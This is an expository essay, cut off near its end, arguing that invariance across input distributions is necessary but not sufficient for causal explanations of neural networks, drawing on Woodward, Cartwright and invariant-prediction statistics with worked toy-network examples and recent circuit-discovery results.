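# Why invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a causal explanation of a model

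## Causal explanations of a model and the test of invariance

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training method, and training then adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down how the finished network does a task, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set the practical standard that knowledge of the mechanism should let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other goal such as controlling it.

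An explanation in this field usually attributes a network's behaviour to certain quantities inside it. One test is to run the network on a different mix of inputs and check whether the relation between those quantities and the output stays the same. Statisticians call this invariance. They developed the test for genes and other systems whose workings they could not inspect directly.

### Activations, components and circuits

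When a network runs on an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. Most networks compute activations in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion that starts from the input. Each layer applies its own function to the previous layer's activations, and the last layer's activations are the output.

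A component is a part of the network that does one piece of this work. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position and often retrieve facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each component takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components, which lets researchers separate out what a single component contributes.

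Many neurons (single activations) respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, so researchers explain models using directions in activation space as well as neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations. The term "internal quantity" covers neurons, directions, the outputs of attention heads, and any other values that the activations determine. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

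### What a causal explanation claims

A candidate explanation consists of a set of internal quantities and the claim that they produce the behaviour. A typical claim, as given in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), is that some component, path or circuit causally supports a behaviour of the original network. This is a stronger claim than that the component is active whenever the behaviour occurs.

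In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. Both explanations could fit equally well on familiar prompts, but they imply different behavior on new ones. A model that reacts to the mention of a group would refuse harmless questions about it, and might comply with a toxic request that names no group.

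Researchers often word such findings more strongly than their methods allow. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. They judged the claims by the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures overly strong wording, not how many findings are wrong. Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten deliberately chosen papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims required. A further audit of thirty papers had similar results.

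### Observing a quantity and setting it

To observe an internal quantity, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the quantity and the output each time, and examines how they vary together. To intervene on it, the researcher overwrites the quantity in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed from the new value. In the usual notation, P(y | x) is the probability of output y among runs in which the quantity happens to have the value x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets the quantity to x and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it is.

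The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. In that case the activations would still predict refusal, but overwriting them might not change whether the model refuses. To test this, a researcher can run the network normally, run it again on the same input with the activations set to other values, and subtract one result from the other. Mueller and colleagues use this difference, the indirect effect, as the standard measure of a quantity's causal influence.

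The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which the note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates with everyday examples. Association is about what one observation implies for another, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention is about the effect of an action, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. A counterfactual question is about a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Data from a lower level do not in general settle a question at a higher one, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this holds for almost all causal models. In the invariance test, a researcher changes the inputs but only observes the network's internals, so the evidence about internal quantities stays at the level of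 association.

### Why access to every weight does not settle the matter

In most sciences, researchers cannot observe the mechanism directly and have to infer it from data. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who had the mechanism could work out any causal fact by calculation or simulation. People who study neural networks do have the mechanism. They can run the network on any input, stop the computation at any step, change any number and continue, and the result will be exactly repeatable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore grant in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

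A network's computation graph, the complete record of which number feeds into which, is a full causal account of how the input becomes the output, but Mueller and colleagues note that it is too large to interpret directly. People want a short description in a few variables, and they still have to check whether any proposed description is correct.

In a small example from Stanford AI Lab, a network takes in three numbers and returns their sum without error, using three hidden neurons. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, holds the third separately, and then combines the results. It might equally well add the last two first, or never form a partial sum. All these procedures give the same answers, so we can't tell from a perfect score on addition which one the network uses.

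Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as the model from those whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, and they want the second kind. Even then, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms fitted the same network.

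### The test stated formally

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the statistical form of the invariance test. The method takes data collected under several conditions, or environments, and looks for variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. In one example, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the data with knockouts than in the data without. Among samples with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity no longer differed significantly between the two sets of data.

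For a neural network, let Y be the output and let X_S stand for the internal quantities that a candidate explanation names. An environment e is one distribution of inputs on which a researcher runs the network, and P_e denotes probabilities in that environment. The candidate passes the test if

P_e(Y = y | X_S = x) = P_f(Y = y | X_S = x)

for every pair of tested environments e and f, every output y, and every value x that occurs in both. In short, P_e(Y | X_S) is the same for every environment e. To carry out the test, a researcher runs the network on inputs from each environment, sorts the runs by the value of X_S, and compares the outputs across environments within each group.

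The quantities named in an explanation may be more common in one environment than in another. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, lets their distribution change freely and requires only that the environments neither act directly on the outcome nor alter the mechanism behind it. He also distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set that may occur later. For example, a study may cover ten countries while its readers care about all the others. Passing the test therefore shows invariance only across the environments that have been tried.

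### An example network

A small network can illustrate the test. Its input is two independent bits, U and V. Inside the network, A and B are copies of U, and D is a copy of V. The network computes its decision as Y = 2A + D and never uses B. It then makes a copy of the decision, R = Y, which affects nothing.

Three environments differ only in how often each bit is 1. In environment 1, P(U = 1) and P(V = 1) are both 0.5. In environment 2, the probabilities are 0.9 for U and 0.5 for V, and in environment 3 they are 0.5 for U and 0.9 for V. The table lists the four possible inputs, the values that follow from each, and each input's probability in each environment.

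| U | V | A | B | D | Y | R | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The output Y varies between environments when no internal quantities are held fixed. The probability that Y = 3 is 0.25 in environment 1 and 0.45 in environments 2 and 3, and the average of Y is 1.5 in environment 1, 2.3 in environment 2 and 1.9 in environment 3. A candidate explanation passes the invariance test if this variation disappears among runs that have the same values of the internal quantities it includes.

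Geiger and colleagues define a parent of a variable as any other variable whose value can affect it while everything else stays fixed. Changing A from 0 to 1 with D fixed raises Y by 2, and changing D from 0 to 1 with A fixed raises Y by 1. Changing B alone does not change Y. So A and D are the parents, or direct causes, of Y, and U and V influence Y only through them.

Observing B also differs from setting it. If we observe B = 1, we can conclude that Y is 2 or 3, because B = 1 means that U = 1 and hence that A = 1. But if we set B to 1 on a run where U = 0, Y is still 0 or 1.

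A correct and complete causal explanation should pass the invariance test, as long as the change of environment leaves the mechanism that produces the output intact. Passing does not show that an explanation is correct and complete, because three kinds of faulty explanation can also pass. The first names a stable correlate, a quantity that occurs with the output in every environment tested but does not help to produce it. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes that a hidden common cause is enough to create such a relation. The second names a downstream readout, which the network computes from its decision, so it reflects the decision without causing it. The third names a partial mechanism, presenting one real cause of the behaviour as the whole explanation.

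## Three meanings of invariance, and which of them tests for causes

The word "invariance" refers to three different properties, which differ in what changes during the test. This is why several philosophers can treat invariance as the mark of a causal relation even though stable correlates, downstream readouts and partial mechanisms can all pass an invariance test.

The test described so far checks for invariance across environments, where only the inputs change. Invariance under intervention is a stronger property, which requires the relation to hold even after a researcher sets the supposed cause to a new value. In the example network, A and B are both copies of U, so Y = 2A + D and Y = 2B + D are both true on every input. The first equation still holds when a researcher overwrites A, but the second fails when they overwrite B.

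People may also call an analysis invariant when it returns the same components on every run, perhaps with a new sample of inputs or a new random seed. This kind of invariance is a property of the method. Suppose a method ranks the internal quantities of the example network by their correlation with Y. It will rank R first on every run because R always equals Y, even though R has no effect on Y. Repeatability is therefore not a test for causes, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

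### Haavelmo's autonomy

Economists noticed early that some relations survive change better than others. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, called this property autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. In his example, speed tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate formula linking pressure on the throttle to a car's top speed. A driver could rely on the formula, but it would not explain how the engine worked, and it might fail if any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, which describe how particular parts work, would still hold.

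Haavelmo defined degrees of autonomy by imagining all the structures an economy might realistically have. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of those structures. He called a relation "confluent" if it comes from combining several others. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and is usually less so, because a change in any one of them can break it.

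Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, applies this idea to two sets of equations that fit the same data. A version with simple numbers, and without error terms, has two quantities w and p that influence each other, and two outside influences x and z:

w = x + 0.5p and p = z + 0.5w.

Solving for w and p gives

w = (4/3)x + (2/3)z and p = (2/3)x + (4/3)z.

Both pairs of equations describe the same observations. If p stops influencing w, the first equation in the original pair becomes w = x and the equation for p still holds, but all four coefficients in the solved pair change, to 1, 0, 1/2 and 1. The pairs also make different predictions about what happens if someone raises w by 1 from outside. The original pair predicts that p rises by 0.5, while the solved pair, read as a causal model, predicts that p stays the same. We could not tell which is right from any amount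 of data on the undisturbed system.

Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from observed constancy. Autonomy concerns hypothetical changes in the structure, but how long a relation actually holds depends on which changes occur. Similarly, he noted that a factor with a large potential influence on an outcome can have almost no influence in a particular data set because it hardly varied there. If every test input to the example network had V = 0, the equation Y = 2A would fit perfectly and D would seem irrelevant.

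### Woodward's account of causal relations

The philosopher James Woodward developed autonomy into an account of causal explanation. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that an explanatory generalisation must relate changes in one thing to changes in another, and must keep holding under at least some interventions on the supposed cause.

The first requirement rules out statements such as "all men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant". The statement is true, but on a plain reading it covers only men who take the pills. If we read it as a claim that taking the pills makes a difference, it is false.

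The second requirement depends on what counts as an intervention. Roughly, an intervention on X must change X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with any other cause of Y. In Woodward's example, a fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. If we lower the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm will follow, but this won't tell us whether barometers cause storms. If we instead use a random number generator to pick a high or low reading and nail the dial in place, the reading will no longer predict the storm.

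Woodward contrasts such interventions with changes in background conditions. His example is the generalisation that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. It would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or if China had had different leaders. Although it holds across a huge range of conditions, it is an accident, since a penny put into the pocket does not turn into a dime. Woodward concludes that any generalisation, however accidental, will survive some changes in background conditions.

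Invariance in this sense comes in degrees. An equation for how water and fertiliser affect a plant's height may hold for modest amounts of both but fail for large ones, and it will fail if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks we can still use it to explain the plant's height within the range where it holds. A relation that holds under a wider range of interventions gives a deeper explanation.

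Woodward holds that X causing Y means that Y changes under a suitable intervention on X. His definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to something else. But it refers only to causal relations other than the one between X and Y, such as whether the intervention also reaches Y by a second route, so a researcher can apply it without already knowing whether X causes Y.

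Woodward refines this claim in a chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science*, edited by Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens (2008), because a cause can act by two routes that cancel out. Let Z = 2X and Y = 6X − 3Z. Raising X by 1 adds 6 to Y directly and takes away 6 through Z, so an intervention on X alone leaves Y unchanged. If a second intervention holds Z fixed, raising X by 1 raises Y by 6. A change in Y after an intervention on X therefore shows that X is a cause of Y, but X can still be a cause if intervening on it alone doesn't change Y.

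All of this is consistent with the view that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation of a network, because that view concerns invariance across environments. Changing the inputs changes the internal quantities in the way that changing the weather changes a barometer's reading. A new value of U changes both A and B. Because A is another cause of Y, the change in B does not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

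In 1997 Woodward had already distinguished his notion of invariance from a condition other philosophers call robustness, which is closer to invariance across environments. Robustness requires the probability of an effect, given its cause, to be the same however the cause came about. We can check this from observed frequencies alone, so it cannot distinguish between two causal models that fit those frequencies equally well.

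### Cartwright's two kinds of variation

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, thought that such claims needed exact definitions and proofs. Her paper *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003) gives two definitions each of intervention, invariance and causal correctness. Combining them yields eight versions of the question whether invariance under intervention is a sure sign of a correct causal claim. She answers three of them, yes to two and no to one.

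Her theorems apply to linear deterministic systems. Such a system is a list of quantities together with causal laws, each of which gives one quantity as a weighted sum of its causes. Cartwright makes six assumptions about the laws:

- Every causal law is a true equation.
- If one quantity causes another, the second does not cause the first.
- No effect has two different sets of weights for the same set of causes.
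- A law remains a law if we replace one of the causes in it by that cause's own causes.
- By such replacements, we can bring any two laws for the same effect into the same form.
- No quantities stand in a fixed mathematical relation unless the relation follows from the causal laws.

An equation is causally correct if it records one of the laws. Many equations are true without being laws. In the example network, Y = A + B + D is true on every input, but it gives A half its real weight and gives B a nonzero weight when its real weight is zero.

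Cartwright then distinguishes two things that an "intervention" might change. Under variation of values, the laws stay the same and the quantities that enter the system from outside take new values. Under variation of laws, we consider a different system. To test a quantity q, Cartwright adds a law that gives q a fixed value and deletes every law that has q as its effect. She also deletes the laws that hold only because an influence passes through q. In the example network, a test of A would replace A = U with, say, A = 1 and remove Y = 2U + D, since U affects Y only through A.

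Theorem 1 concerns variation of laws. A true equation is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in all its independent variables (the quantities on its right-hand side). This means it stays true whichever of them we set, alone or in any combination, and whatever values we choose.

Half of the proof is short. When an intervention sets one of the causes in a causally correct equation, the altered system loses the laws that produced that cause and the laws that ran through it. It keeps the equation, because the equation starts from that cause. Cartwright calls this half trivial and remarks that the result depends mainly on the definition of intervention.

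The other half of the proof shows that an incorrect equation must fail some test. By the last assumption, any true equation follows from the causal laws, so an incorrect one must come from combining several of them. It could pass every test only if it followed from laws that no test removes, which are laws in which none of the right-hand quantities appears as an effect. Cartwright shows by induction that no combination of such laws produces an incorrect equation.

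The induction starts with combinations that involve only the quantities in the equation. Every law in such a combination has the outcome on the left and only the named quantities on the right. Two different laws of this kind can exist only if some of the named quantities cause others, and then setting one of those quantities would remove one of the laws. If the combination involves further quantities, Cartwright eliminates them one at a time, replacing each with its own causes.

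### A common cause in numbers

Invariance under variation of values does not test for causes. Cartwright points out that causally correct equations pass this test only because every true equation does. Equations that make two effects of a common cause look like cause and effect also pass.

A system of a form that Cartwright uses shows how this happens. Let C be a common cause of G and H, and let r, s and t be quantities that enter from outside and can take any values:

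C = r, G = C + s and H = 2C + t.

G and H do not affect each other. But the law for G implies that C = G − s, and putting this into the law for H gives

H = 2G − 2s + t,

which looks as though G contributed to H with a weight of 2. The table compares H with the value that this equation gives, first for four sets of outside values and then for a case in which someone sets G to 5.

| Case | r | s | t | C | G | H | 2G − 2s + t |
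|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| r raised by 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| s raised by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| t raised by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Starting values, G set to 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The equation would fit any row we added with new outside values, because it follows from the laws. It fails in the last row because setting G removes the law G = C + s, which the derivation depends on.

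### Predicting differences

Researchers seldom know all the causes of an outcome. An equation that leaves some out is not exactly true, so checking whether it stays true makes no sense. For these cases Cartwright considers regression equations, which give weights for the named causes and put everything else into a remainder uncorrelated with them. Such an equation counts as correct if its weights match those in some true causal law whose remaining terms are not effects of the named causes.

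Cartwright's third result is that we can test equations of this kind by varying values, provided we compare differences. We change the outside cause that belongs to one named quantity, hold every other outside cause fixed, and compare the change in the outcome with the change the equation implies. The equation is correct if and only if it gives the right difference for every named quantity and every size of change.

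Suppose that r, s and t in the common-cause system are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression of H on G then gives G a weight of 1. Raising s by 1 raises G by 1, so the equation implies that H should also rise by 1. H does not change, so the false causal claim fails the test. But if r also happened to rise by 1, G and H would both rise by 2 and the equation would seem right.

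The test therefore works only if all other outside causes stay fixed, including any that nobody has thought of. Cartwright admits that this makes the result harder to use than we might have hoped. Making changes at random reduces the risk of a coincidence but doesn't remove it. We may also need to know how the named quantities affect one another before we can calculate the right differences.

The result also requires the system to be what Cartwright calls epistemically convenient, meaning that each quantity has an outside cause of its own and these outside causes can take any combination of values. In the common-cause system, s is the outside cause for G and t is the one for H.

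### New inputs and overwritten activations

Cartwright wrote about systems of equations, not neural networks. If we apply her definitions to a trained network, running it on new inputs is variation of values, because the inputs come from outside and the parameters stay fixed. Overwriting an activation is variation of laws, because it replaces the rule that computes the activation with one that sets it to a chosen value, and leaves the rules for later layers unchanged.

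Her negative result then applies to every test that only changes the inputs. If an equation between internal quantities and the output is true on every possible input, no new mix of inputs can make it false. This holds for nonlinear networks too. The next table lists four equations that hold on all four inputs to the example network and shows, for each one, the result of running the network with U = 0 and V = 0 and overwriting one quantity.

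| Equation | Overwritten quantity | Y after overwriting | Y according to the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + D | A set to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y = 2B + D | B set to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y = A + B + D | A set to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y = R | R set to 3 | 0 | 3 |

Looking at differences does not help here, because the example network isn't epistemically convenient. Changing U from 0 to 1 with V fixed raises Y by 2 and A and B by 1 each. A weight of 2 for A accounts for the change in Y, and so does a weight of 2 for B. The same problem arises in any network without added noise, because the input determines every activation, so no activation has an outside cause of its own. Cartwright concludes that when a system isn't epistemically convenient, we have to vary the laws to get the variation the test needs.

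An experimenter can also intervene on a variable without cutting off its existing causes. In his chapter in Hartmann and colleagues, Woodward describes chambers of salt solution joined by pipes. An experimenter can add solution to a chamber through a new pipe while the old one keeps running, which Woodward calls a weak intervention, or shut the old pipe and control the amount completely, which he calls a strong one. He relates these to Cartwright's two kinds of variation but does not think the distinctions are identical. In a network, a weak intervention corresponds to adding a chosen amount to an activation while keeping what the network computed. This gives the activation an outside cause of its own, which the test of differences requires.

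Theorem 1 only partly supports interventions inside a network. The harder half of its proof relies on linear combinations of laws, and real networks are not linear. Even in the example network, a causally correct equation need not describe the mechanism. Y = 2U + V is causally correct because U and V cause Y with those weights, and it stays true whatever values we give them, but it contains no variable from inside the network. The theorem does not cover an equation for Y in terms of A alone, because A alone does not determine Y.

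### Criticism of the theorems

Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, objects that the definitions in Theorem 1 assume what scientists have to find out. Cartwright defines an intervention as a change to the true causal system, but scientists usually have only data, which several causal structures may fit equally well. Kawalec therefore redefines an intervention as a step from the set of structures that fit the data beforehand to the set that fits afterwards. Under this definition, a correct equation does not always count as invariant, because the data sometimes also fit a structure in which the supposed effect is the cause.

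Kawalec accepts a version of the other half of the theorem, that invariance implies correctness, but doubts that researchers can often rely on it, because its assumptions are hard to check and an unmeasured common cause can undermine the conclusion. In an example he takes from the statistician David Freedman, investigators at various times attributed cervical cancer to tissue irritation, syphilis, herpes and chlamydia, before evidence from molecular biology and other fields pointed to certain types of human papillomavirus. Kawalec also finds the proof ambiguous, because Cartwright moves between the invariance of a causal system and the invariance of our representation of it.

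These objections are weaker for a trained network than for medicine, because a researcher can read the network's causal structure from its computation graph and measure every activation. The objections become somewhat stronger when an explanation is about concepts, such as toxicity or the mention of a demographic group. The researcher then has to decide which directions in activation space represent each concept, and may overlook a direction that influences both the named quantity and the output.

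Theorem 1 requires altered systems in which one law has changed and the others have not, but Cartwright points out that a system can exist without such variants existing for us to observe. Woodward and others hold that causal systems generally allow this kind of separate change, which they call modularity. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causality without it. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged that her comments had exposed gaps in their earlier argument for a related principle about causes and probabilities, though some of her criticisms did not persuade them. The difficulty hardly arises for individual activations, since software can overwrite any one of them without changing the code that computes the rest.

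Cartwright ends her paper doubting whether the distinction can be applied. Someone planning a randomised trial may be unable to tell whether the treatment will change a value within the existing system or change the system itself, and Cartwright writes that she does not know how to answer that question. Woodward replies by comparing a strong intervention to a switch. A quantity depends on its usual causes until the switch is turned on, and then it depends only on the intervention. A researcher who overwrites an activation has exactly this kind of switch.

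## Why a correct causal explanation should be invariant, and when it need not be

Changing only the inputs is a weaker test of a causal claim than overwriting activations, but a correct and complete explanation should still pass it. The argument for this depends on premises that often don't hold in practice, and when one doesn't hold, a real cause can fail the test.

### The argument and its proof

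Peters and colleagues proved the result for linear systems and then extended it to rules of any form. Bühlmann restates it in the general version. The premises are:

- A rule f produces the output from all its direct causes and some random noise. In symbols, Y = f(X_pa, ε), where X_pa stands for the direct causes (the parents of Y) and ε for the noise.
- In every environment, the noise is independent of the direct causes and has the same distribution.
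- No environment acts on Y directly or changes f.

The environments may differ in any other way. For example, one may make some values of the direct causes more common, fix a cause at a chosen value, or change how the other variables depend on one another.

To prove the result, take any environment e and any value x of the direct causes. On runs where X_pa = x, the output is f(x, ε), so

P_e(Y = y | X_pa = x) = P_e(f(x, ε) = y | X_pa = x) = P(f(x, ε) = y).

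Bühlmann calls this proof trivial. The first step applies the rule. The second uses the premise that the noise ε is independent of the direct causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The last expression doesn't depend on e, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment.

A trained network normally adds no noise of its own. If Y is the set of probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words, there is no ε and the direct causes completely determine Y. If Y is instead the word that the software samples from those probabilities, ε is the random draw. In the example network, A = 1 and D = 0 give Y = 2 in all three environments, however often that combination occurs in each.

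The result covers only the full set of direct causes. Bühlmann points out that it does not determine which other sets of variables are invariant, and this is the main difficulty in using invariance to search for causes.

### Leaving out a cause

Suppose we explain the example network's output by A alone. On runs where A = 1, the output is 2 + D, so its average depends on how often D is 1. That average is 2.5 in environment 1 and 2.9 in environment 3. A therefore fails the test, even though it has twice as much influence on Y as D.

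The failure is evidence against A being the complete explanation, but A is still a cause, as overwriting it would confirm. The result also depends on which environments we compare. A alone would pass if we compared only environments 1 and 2, because D is equally common in both.

A can fail even when D is equally common in both environments, if A and D are correlated in one of them. Suppose that in an environment 4, U and V are both 0 on half the runs and both 1 on the other half. D is 1 half the time, as in environment 1, but now it is always 1 when A is 1. The table gives the average output for each value of A.

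| | Average Y when A = 0 | Average Y when A = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Environment 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In environment 4, A seems to add 3 to the output instead of 2, because A and D are correlated there and D's contribution is attributed to A. Such correlations are common in real text. For instance, prompts in French mention Paris more often than prompts in English do, so a quantity that responds to the language will tend to vary with one that responds to the city. Statisticians call the source of such a correlation a hidden common cause if nobody has recorded it. An explanation that includes both A and D still passes in environment 4, because the rule has not changed.

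When only A is named, D acts as the noise, and in environment 4 it is no longer independent of A. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for such cases, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the named cause from the output and checks whether the remainder has the same distribution in every environment. Here Y − 2A equals D, which is 0 on half the runs and 1 on the other half in both environments 1 and 4. Y − 3A is always 0 in environment 4 but varies between −1 and 1 in environment 1. The weaker test therefore accepts the correct weight of 2 and rejects 3. It works only if the hidden variable has the same distribution in every environment, so it would not help with environment 3, where D is more common.

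Peters and colleagues also describe a system in which a hidden variable makes the only measured direct cause fail the test, while an indirect cause passes. Someone who treated failure as proof that a variable has no influence would discard the direct cause and keep the indirect one.

Researchers can record every activation in a network, but a short explanation leaves out nearly all of them. In the test, the omitted activations are effectively unobserved.

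An explanation can also include the right causes but combine them incorrectly. Suppose a network computes Z = A × D, and a researcher describes Z as a weighted sum of A and D. In environments where A and D are independent, the best-fitting weight for A equals the average of D, which is 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 3. The weight changes even though A and D are the only direct causes and the rule is the same. Bühlmann notes that if the true relation is strongly nonlinear and the test assumes a linear one, typically no set of variables passes. Comparing outputs across runs with the same A and D avoids this problem because it assumes no formula.

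### Environments that act on the output

Suppose something adds 1 to every output in one environment. The combination A = 1 and D = 0 then gives 3 there and 2 elsewhere, so the correct explanation is not invariant. This could happen with a language model if, between two rounds of testing, the developer fine-tuned the model, added a filter to its answers, or changed how randomly it picks each word.

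Peters and colleagues show that if an environment acts directly on the outcome, no set of variables passes the test unless two influences cancel exactly. So if every candidate fails, even one that includes far more variables than anyone thinks necessary, it makes sense to check the environments before rejecting the candidates. If only a few environments act directly on the outcome, researchers can use a looser test that accepts a set of variables if the relation holds in all but a few environments.

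Researchers can create the same problem by how they sort their data. Peters and colleagues require that the division into environments not depend on the outcome or on anything the outcome affects. For example, a model might refuse a certain kind of request half the time, depending on the random draw. If a researcher puts the refusals in one environment and the answers in another, the probability of refusal given the direct causes is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, even though the mechanism is the same in both.

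### Different mechanisms for different inputs

A network's rule can be fixed and still treat different inputs differently. Suppose a network computes Y = A when a switch C is 1, and Y = D when C is 0. The explanation "the output copies A" is correct for half of the possible inputs. If the proportion of inputs with C = 1 changes, the relation between A and Y also changes, and the explanation fails. A researcher can repair the explanation by including C and D, or by limiting it to inputs where C = 1.

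Language models seem to contain many such switches. A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports distinctly different circuits for different prompt formats. Circuits for prompts in different languages shared components, but the signals inside those components differed.

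A single circuit can score well on a mixed set of prompts even when the model uses two different mechanisms for them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles in different ways and ran existing search methods on the mixture. The methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms and matched the model about as well as circuits found for each task separately. Even within one task, circuits found on different variants sometimes did poorly on each other's examples. The paper proposes grouping the examples before searching for circuits and treating each grouping as a hypothesis to test.

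### Why a whole network passes automatically

If an explanation consists of the entire network, we learn nothing from its invariance, because the weights don't change with the input and the output is always the same function of the input. The complete set of activations at any layer also passes the test automatically, because everything after that layer is a fixed calculation. In a large network, the test rarely applies to such a set, because two different prompts almost never produce identical activations throughout a layer, so there are almost no matching runs to compare.

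The requirement becomes informative when someone simplifies the description, because each simplification might remove something that matters. One simplification is to drop D from the explanation of the example network, and another is to merge several values into one. For example, let G be 1 when at least one of A and D is 1, and 0 otherwise. When G = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.33 in environment 1, 0.05 in environment 2 and 0.47 in environment 3. G depends on both direct causes and nothing else, but it fails the requirement because it treats three different situations as one.

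An explanation in terms of a human concept can fail an invariance test because the concept is too coarse. For example, "the model refuses because the request is toxic" treats insults, threats and other toxic content as one variable. If the model reacts more strongly to threats than to insults, the link between toxicity and refusal will depend on what share of the toxic prompts are threats. The explanation could then fail the test even though the model does respond to toxic content.

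### Circuits that change from one search to the next

A method can also be invariant in the sense that it gives the same answer each time. Barez and colleagues call this stability and make it one of their standards for judging explanations, which should also hold when the settings change slightly or the prompt is paraphrased. The evidence on circuit discovery does not support the conclusion that a circuit that keeps changing cannot be real. That conclusion would be a natural extension of the argument for invariance, since the mechanism is fixed and a good method should therefore keep finding the same circuit.

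Most automated searches score each edge (a connection between two components) by how much the output changes when the signal along it comes from a different input. They average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as estimation from a sample and measure how much the estimate varies. In GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such work, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half its mean. With a fast approximation that many studies use, it was often larger than the mean.

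They then searched for circuits in three language models on three simple tasks, measuring the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561 when they resampled the prompts at random from the original set, 0.790 with newly generated prompts, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling produced the least agreement, although it changes neither the model nor the kind of prompt and so is unlikely to have changed the mechanism. Much of the variation must therefore come from the search.

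The circuit found also depends on the search settings. In one model, on a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method found circuits with an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so we can't choose between them by error rate.

Some of this variation should shrink with more data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes repeated searches in image models, with 20 circuits for each image class at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 images. The overlap between circuits rose steadily as the datasets grew.

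### Whether different circuits compute different things

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

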